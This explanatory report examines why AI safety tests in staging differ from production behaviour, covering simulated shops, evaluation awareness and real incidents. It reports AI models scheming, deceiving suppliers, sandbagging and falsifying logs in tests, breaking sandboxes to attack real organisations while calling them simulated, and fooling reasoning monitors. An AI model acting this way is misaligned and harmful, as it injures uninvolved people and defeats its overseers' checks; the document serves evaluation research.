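A scammer also has to find victims, and testers can study that search without involving any people. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Web-Enabled Simulation, in which bots use a platform's real software while isolated from its real users. Facebook's version, WW, runs on the company's own code, which has hundreds of millions of lines.

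A scam simulation needs at least two bots, a scammer and a target. The scammer learns by trial and error and earns a reward for finding suitable targets, while the target follows fixed rules. An adjustable layer between the bots and the platform controls what the bots can see and do. Engineers can use it to test a new restriction, such as a limit on how often an account may act, without rewriting the platform. A program then searches for settings that obstruct the scammer but hardly affect ordinary users.

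Ahlgren and colleagues call the use of real software "platform realism", and it is the method's main strength. If a code change lets one bot read another's private messages, the flaw is in the code that real users depend on. For some faults, the bots don't have to resemble people. In a test of Facebook's Messenger, they only had to message one another regularly, because certain bugs showed up as a drop in the number of messages sent.

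The simulation can therefore help estimate the share of people a scammer reaches, but not the share who believe the scam. If engineers write a rule that a target answers one stranger in three, the simulation works out the consequences of that assumption without testing it. Ahlgren and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes building bots that respond to bad actors the way normal users would. A language model would write more natural replies than these rules, but making the bots trust scammers as often as real people do would remain a problem.

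Another limitation is that WW's bots call the platform's internal functions directly instead of going through the screen. The design of a warning page, which mattered so much in the bank study, therefore has no effect on them.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The other risk is that people manipulate an agent, and the best-documented comparison between simulation and real life for this risk involves vending machines. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark created at the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee.

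An equation simulates the customers. For each product, a language model sets normal daily sales, a reference price and how strongly demand responds to price. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the weather and the choice of products, and adds random variation. The same model writes the suppliers' emails. A customer can buy or not buy, but can't complain, flatter the agent or ask for a discount.

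In the real version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. Anthropic says in *Project Vend* that it wanted to see how the simulated research carried over to the physical world. The customers were employees, who could talk to Claudius on Slack.

Customers soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes. Other customers then used the codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted, and it gave some goods away. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

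The benchmark did reveal another kind of failure that later occurred in the office. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. In the office, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to email company security. In both settings, the agent acted on a false belief and made things worse. This failure can arise from the agent's own earlier messages, so a simulation can produce it even without customers who talk to the agent.

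The comparison does not measure how well results transfer, because the published tests used different models and tools in the two settings. The real shop was also partly staged. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

### Who was trying to fool the agents

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. People tried to fool the agents several times a day at most sites. One customer got $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 by presenting the deal as an investment in the business. In a one-dollar sale, an agent accepted orders, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck, that would have cost about $493,000 to fill, and later cancelled them.

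These customers were also playing a role, in a way. They knew that nobody would deliver a car for a dollar and that nobody would call the police. A real fraudster has more to fear, but also more to gain, and might spend weeks on an attempt instead of a few minutes. Andon Labs admits that such eager testers made the tests somewhat less realistic. In terms of the production-rate formula, the offices had far too many manipulation attempts, though the fraction that succeed may still be informative.

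In the second phase of the experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic says this was partly because employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer or weaker attacks. When Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they also found ways to get free goods.

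Even the improved agents accepted claims without evidence. One employee said a whole department had voted for a certain name for the shop's AI chief executive. Claudius believed this and eventually announced that a member of staff had won the job. In another case, the agents were ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions until a colleague told them US law bans such contracts.

The onion case shows that an office also has people who help the agent. Andon Labs found that reminders from its own staff or well-meaning customers could get an agent back on track. The simulated customers in the original benchmark could neither manipulate the agent nor correct it. An agent that serves customers one at a time, with no colleagues watching, might do worse than the office shops.

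Later simulations added some of the missing pressure. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a version that runs for a simulated year and draws on lessons from the real machines. It includes dishonest suppliers and unreliable deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Claude Opus 5 won the Arena version with a profit of $11,182. It made price agreements with rivals and secretly broke them, lied to suppliers about better offers, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

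The Arena tests whether an agent will deceive others for profit. This doesn't require realistic victims, because a lie to a supplier is recorded whether or not the supplier believes it. The profit is harder to interpret, because it depends on how easily simulated suppliers and rival agents fall for the lies. A complaint also puts much less pressure on an agent than a group of colleagues would if they had known it for months and could see one another's discounts.

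Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026) describes Luna, a physical store run by an AI, and Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* page reports that another agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. Researchers could use stores like these to learn how often ordinary customers try to manipulate an agent, which they can't learn from tests in an office full of AI researchers.

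### How much realism each question needs

A tester can find out whether a model will write a scam on request, or whether an agent will ever grant an absurd discount, without simulating people realistically. The tester needs only the request and a record of the response. The agent test should also include the agent's real permissions and any checks on them, because a discount that the checkout would reject does no harm.

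Stakes matter most in tests of whether people will hand over something valuable. A tester can create small real stakes by paying participants in advance and letting them lose part of the money if they fall for a scam. Participants still risk far less than their savings, but this is probably a better test than asking them for an invented password. Attackers need stakes too. A cash prize for anyone who gets an agent to break a specific rule would attract more persistent attempts than employees make as a joke.

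Surprise matters for any estimate of how many people will click. People can consent to a test and still be surprised by it if enough time passes in between. For instance, they could agree to receive harmless test scams at some point during the next year, and most would have stopped watching for them by the third month. The employees in the 2026 trial received their warning only a week before the first emails went out.

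A realistic relationship takes time to develop, and a simulation can't safely shorten that time while nobody knows how fast people come to trust an AI. Testing is easier when the agent is the one being manipulated, because a tester can give it a believable written history of months of friendly dealings with a customer and then have that customer ask for something improper.

Organisational context determines whether anyone stops a deception that has begun to work. An employee who receives a strange payment request can ask a colleague, and an agent may need a manager's approval. A test will overstate the harm if it leaves out these checks and understate it if it includes them in name only. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and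 had many of the same weaknesses. If the production system will have a human approver, a model is a poor stand-in, and so is a human with no other work to do.

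## Whether the model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. This belief may affect the model's behaviour by changing what it thinks is at stake. An agent that concludes the company, the files and the angry customer are all invented may take risks it would avoid with a real customer, while one that concludes someone is grading its conduct may behave better than usual. Test results can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in production, even when every file and tool response matches production.

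Suppose an agent misreports its work in 1% of the sessions it classifies as real use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 95% of sessions correctly in both production and staging, it misreports its work in about 0.96% of production sessions but only 0.15% of staging sessions, so the staging test understates the production rate more than sixfold.

Test recognition also distorts comparisons between versions. If the next version recognises 99% of tests but is otherwise the same, its staging rate falls to 0.11%. It looks about a quarter safer, although its production rate has not changed.

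If testers knew whether the model took each session for a test or for real use, they could correct the estimate by reweighting, as with session length. But nobody can observe that directly, and what a model writes about its situation may be incomplete or wrong.

### Spotting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) reported the first broad measurements of whether models can tell a test from real use. The researchers showed models transcripts from both and asked which were which. This measures an ability that a model may never use. For instance, a model that recognises a competition mathematics problem as a test has little reason to answer it differently.

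Researchers search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" to find out whether it mentions being tested without being asked. This misses anything the model doesn't write down. Showing that awareness changes behaviour is harder, because researchers have to alter the clues about whether a situation is real and see whether the model acts differently.

A model can also reason about oversight without deciding whether it is in a test. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model, when the scenario doesn't raise the subject. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it is talking to a real customer. OpenAI considers this undesirable in production too, because such a model may misbehave when it concludes that nobody is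 watching.

Williams and colleagues measured all of these except the effect on behaviour, using GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and ordinary evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as production or a test. Other monitors checked the original model's reasoning for metagaming and for awareness of an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as intended.

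| Material | Detector called it a test | Reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
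| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The measures can differ widely for the same test. The detector recognised every reward-hacking test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in only 1.2% of them and metagaming in 76%. A developer who searched only for explicit remarks about being in a test would have missed most of the metagaming. The zeros in the last four rows are unsurprising because those tests measure ability, not alignment.

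For replayed conversations, all three rates were close to those in production or somewhat lower. This is good evidence that replay removes the obvious signs of a test, but it covers an easy case. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, whereas a candidate model has to continue from replies that a different model wrote, and might notice the difference. The figures also come from chat, where there are no invented files or services to make a model suspicious.

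Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. OpenAI staff checked flagged samples by hand and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal coding conversations.

### Which way awareness pushes behaviour

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would consider harmful in reality, so the test overstates the risk. The test may instead understate the risk if the model thinks someone is testing its alignment and holds back. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for both kinds of suspicion in eight recent models.

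Researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. They counted how often the model instead tried to attack outsiders uninvolved in the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among the newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

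The newer Anthropic models appeared much safer, but they were also much better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards, it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases. Its successors did both far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the apparent improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of the test.

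In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool responses were made up. It might therefore behave better with real tools than it did in the test, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Awareness of being tested can't explain every low score. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but the reason it gave in its reasoning was mainly practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might attempt attacks in production if the real obstacles are weaker than the simulated ones.

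These are correlations, and the models differ in many ways besides awareness. OpenAI's metagaming study instead followed one model, o3, through part of its training. During training meant only to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test of whether it would lie to a safety board, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misconduct ended about where it started.

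Training between the end of the capability stage and release reduced both metagaming and misconduct in one test and increased both in another. In the first, the model could falsify logs to hide readings above a limit. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the second, the model learned that a high score would stop its release, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

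Awareness of a test therefore doesn't shift a model's behaviour in a consistent direction. A model that recognises a test may still misjudge what the tester wants, or give more weight to another consequence. The large fall in the log test is also ambiguous, because OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or stopped writing that reasoning down.

Testers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by applying a standard factor to its failure rate. Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test can also skew that rate, because the remaining runs may involve subtler or less dangerous situations.

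### When a model takes real systems for a test

A model that makes the opposite mistake, and treats real systems as part of a test, can do immediate damage. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

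Each model's exercise was to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built it.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company with the same name as the fictional one, but continued. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It released harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

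In its July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It argued that the models had believed the prompt, perhaps reasonably. It was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which it described as reading evidence in whatever way justifies their actions, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model had repeatedly tried to give up on its broken task, but a misconfiguration stopped the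 command for doing so from working.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a test exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, noting that one partner built all four environments. This explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there.

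An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the same month is evidence against a purely operational explanation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice. Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software maintainer, whom it described in its reasoning as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

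The environment was also partly responsible in that case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. But the false claim that there was no internet can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct.

Most of the detailed evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in how people judge its models. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. In October, Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same kind of access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic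 incidents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the separate OpenAI incident.

### Signs of reality and signs of permission

To find out what drove the models' behavior, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the incident transcripts with altered evidence. This is a more direct test of whether a model's view of its situation changes its actions than reading its reasoning.

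For Opus 4.7, the researchers added a sign either that the company was real or that the model had no permission to touch its systems.

| What the researchers added | Any action against the real system | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner saying access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

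The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would mean the first two totals differ by one replay. The sign of reality probably had little effect because it gave the model no new information. When asked during the incident transcript, Opus 4.7 said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had authorisation 75% of the time. More realistic targets would therefore not have made this model more careful. A test of its conduct has to match how clearly a real system marks what is off limits.

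Mythos 5 was harder to influence. Stronger evidence that the target was real, given just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan, and it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of those replays.

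The bias was clearest when the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise real systems, but something about being in the middle of the task made it less likely to do so.

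Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A short staging test that states the rules just before the dangerous moment may therefore make a model look more obedient than it will be after hours of work.

The replays also undercut the encouraging part of the July account, that the internal research model stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been partly luck. But when the model had a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay, soon after finding that its original target had gone.

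Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action in the AISI incident. They took the summary that Mythos 5 used to continue its work and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four, the model usually classified an attack as harmful and out of scope when asked. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 simulated runs. Adding a section instructing it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

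Five of the other six models in the comparison also often continued, even though they said in separate questioning that an attack would harm a real person. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the wording. Still, asking a model in a staging test what it would do, or whether something is wrong, is a poor substitute for giving it the chance to act.

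All these replays begin partway through a transcript, so some of the misconduct may come from the model continuing what it had already started. In the longer replays, simulated tool responses may also have let the model tell that it was being tested. Both problems affect every condition, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Re-creating the incidents in simulation

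Anthropic also built new exercises using the same kind of automated auditor as Petri. Each contained a realistic simulated internet and a task that the model could not complete using only the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

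In all of these harmful runs, the model described something as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they described the environment as a simulation.

Anthropic gives several reasons to doubt that these rates apply to real use. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and messages from supposed humans may have read like a language model's writing. If a model behaves worse because it has correctly noticed that it is in a simulation, the test overstates how badly it would behave with real people. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation when it wasn't, so a model could make the same mistake in production and behave worse there too.

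The auditor also tried to bring out bad behaviour, which raises the rate above what a fixed environment would give. Nobody knows how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear permissions. The 82% can't be used as a forecast without correcting for both.

A comparison with AISI's 100 challenges shows how much the setup matters. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of Anthropic's runs, but attempted an attack on outsiders in at most 1% of AISI's. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Anthropic's definition of severe harm includes faking an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Both teams found Mythos 5 the worst by a wide margin, and this agreement is more useful to a developer than either rate.

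Even that ranking doesn't hold everywhere. Anthropic also ran coding tasks outside cybersecurity that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was the most likely to try, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%).

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They point out that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real. This advice is sound for finding out whether a model can fail in a certain way. It doesn't help much in estimating how often the model will fail in real use, because a model may say it is in a simulation in most test runs but in fewer than one real session in a hundred.

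Training may contribute to the mistake. Many training environments are simulations, so Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation in those cases, and the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training is only a possible cause.

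When a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation, graders that read its reasoning can adopt the same belief and undercount the resulting failures. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Given only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

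### Realism against isolation

Live internet access makes a test more realistic but lets the model harm people who never agreed to take part. In its July account, Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against this risk, but its own policy has since moved firmly towards isolation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) sets out rules for partners who test models with reduced safeguards. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model. Testers should check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, watch the run live and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits. Tests that need the internet require a separate decision about whether the tester can reliably catch and stop a run in which the model does so.

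One rule is that a prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to explain away whatever it finds online.

Clear limits make a test safer, but they can also make it less like production, where ordinary users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. In the Opus 4.7 replays, an explicit prohibition strongly affected the model's behavior. A developer who tests only with complete instructions will learn only how the model behaves when every limit is stated. Incomplete instructions belong in the test as well, inside a sandbox secure enough that a bad decision can't affect anyone outside it.

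Southern reported that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. AISI also no longer gives models live access by default. Both now rely more on simulated services, which a capable model may recognise as simulated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident for this reason.

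Better simulations would make tests harder to recognise, but they could also make models more likely to mistake real use for a test. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a model can't treat a target's realism as clear evidence that it is real. If models regularly encounter realistic fakes in training and testing, a realistic website in production gives them less reason to be careful.

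It is safer to aim for a model that stays within the same limits whether it classifies a task as a test or as real use. Testers can check for this by running the same task with clues that it is real, with clues that it is fake, and with no clues. If the model behaves the same way each time, its ability to recognize a test matters much less when predicting its behavior in production. If its behavior changes, testers at least know in which direction the staging result is likely to be wrong.

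## Differences between the build tested and the build released

A model that does not treat tests differently from real use can still behave differently after release if the software around it has changed. Users get a build, which is the exact combination of model, system prompt, settings and surrounding software that runs. One setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Software also controls how much of the conversation the model sees, and filters may block a request or a reply. The hardware and the number of simultaneous users can also affect the output. Any of these can change while the model stays the same, and OpenAI suspected that a mismatch of this kind caused the worst errors in its GPT-5.4 forecasts.

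A developer can't reproduce its users in staging, but it controls most of the build and could in principle reproduce the build exactly. Even so, Anthropic and xAI have both published accounts of builds that passed their tests and then failed in production.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three product changes. None of them altered the model or affected the API, so an outside evaluator who tested the same model through the API during those weeks would have found nothing wrong.

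Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, lowering the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the results slightly worse and most tasks much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and after many complaints Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that internal testing caught none of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one.

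The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block, so the model had less and less of that record as it worked. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

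This change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's staff did not notice the bug in daily use. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left for an hour and then resumed, a case that is easy to leave out of a test. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the builds meant for customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

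The third change was a line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the prompt limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. InfoQ mentions a user who reported that the length instructions were still there afterwards, so outsiders may not agree on which build they had.

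These changes alone gave people who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code five different configurations in under seven weeks. A test result from one of those weeks might not have applied in the next. The overlap also made the complaints inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Users' records provided some of the missing evidence. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying the code before editing it to editing first. This change fits Anthropic's account, although either the lower effort or the lost reasoning could have caused it.

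Many of Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. Anthropic promised that more of them would use the exact public build, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Using the public build addresses differences like the message-queue experiment, but it would have helped less with the display change, which hid the bug in customers' builds too. To find the bug, someone would also have had to resume an idle session in a setup where the display change didn't suppress it.

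### How the same changes could affect safety

These were failures of quality, and Anthropic did not report that Claude Code had become more dangerous, but each change could also have removed a safety behaviour. For example, an agent might work out that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's records and decide to ask before deleting anything in it. If that decision exists only in the agent's reasoning and the software discards the reasoning, the agent may delete the folder a few turns later, even though it would have asked first in a short test.

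A 25-word limit on text between actions leaves a model little room to give a warning, and a 100-word limit on its final reply may lead it to omit that some tests still fail. At lower reasoning effort, a model has less opportunity to notice that a command goes beyond its task.

A loss of safety would probably take longer to discover than a loss of quality. People complained about the forgetful agent because it annoyed them many times a day. If an agent began asking for confirmation before 90% of risky deletions instead of 99%, most users would notice only that it interrupted them less often.

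### Faults in Anthropic's servers

An earlier set of failures came from the servers that run the model. In its first notice, from August 2025, Anthropic blamed a faulty rollout that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic's fuller account in September, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three overlapping faults.

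The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse replies. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the error affected some users much more than others. On Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, so an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 there would probably have seen nothing unusual.

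The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply, or obvious errors in code.

The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next words, and the bug sometimes made it leave out the most probable one. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Code could therefore pass on a staging server with those tools running and then fail in production. A workaround from December 2024 had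 masked the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries new versions on small groups first, but these checks did not reveal the faults. Anthropic says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of a task may not change the final score. A wrong word might affect a safety test more, because a refusal can depend on the first few words of the reply. If a server drops the word that would have started the refusal, the model may go on to help.

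Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bad replies harder to study. The company has since built evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Testing on production servers is a good way to prevent mismatches between the build tested and the build released, because there is no separate copy. It doesn't require real users. Testers can send questions by the same route as customers' requests, and if the model only writes text, this affects no one. An agent would still need simulated tools. Testers would also need to send enough questions to trigger a fault that affects fewer than 1 in 100 requests.

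A server fault can also harm users directly, even when the model behaves well. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports that a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang, the software Cloudflare used to run the language model. The bug exposed parts of one request's KV cache, the server's working data about text it has already processed, to other requests. A staging server that handles one request at a time can't reveal such a leak, because there is no other request in progress whose data could be exposed.

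### Grok's outdated instructions

Grok, the chatbot that answers people on the social network X, lost a safety behaviour in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

According to xAI, an update on the night of 7 July changed the code that handles posts before they reach Grok, adding outdated instructions to the model's input. xAI identified the lines responsible by removing parts of the text and rerunning the system. The lines, quoted in Willison (2025), were instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok responded to posts containing hate speech with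 more hate speech. xAI switched Grok off on X about 16 hours after the update.

xAI's usual procedure was to test the language model alone, then test it again with Grok's system prompt and tools in place. But a later change elsewhere in the code could still alter what the model read. xAI did not say whether it had repeated the tests after the update.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." If the outdated instructions caused the harm, xAI's tests never included them. If the public instructions did, they were part of the system prompt that xAI says it tests, and the tests failed to expose the problem. The first explanation reflects better on xAI, though the two changes may also have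 worked together.

The model was also part of the cause. A few careless lines of instructions were enough to make Grok post hate speech, and a different model might have ignored them. Developers can test for this weakness in staging by adding plausible mistakes to the system prompt, such as instructions from an old version, and checking which safety behaviours remain.

### Refusals and safety checks under load

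A staging server often handles one request at a time, while a production server processes many together in a batch to save money. The size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. Occasionally this changes one word of a reply, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

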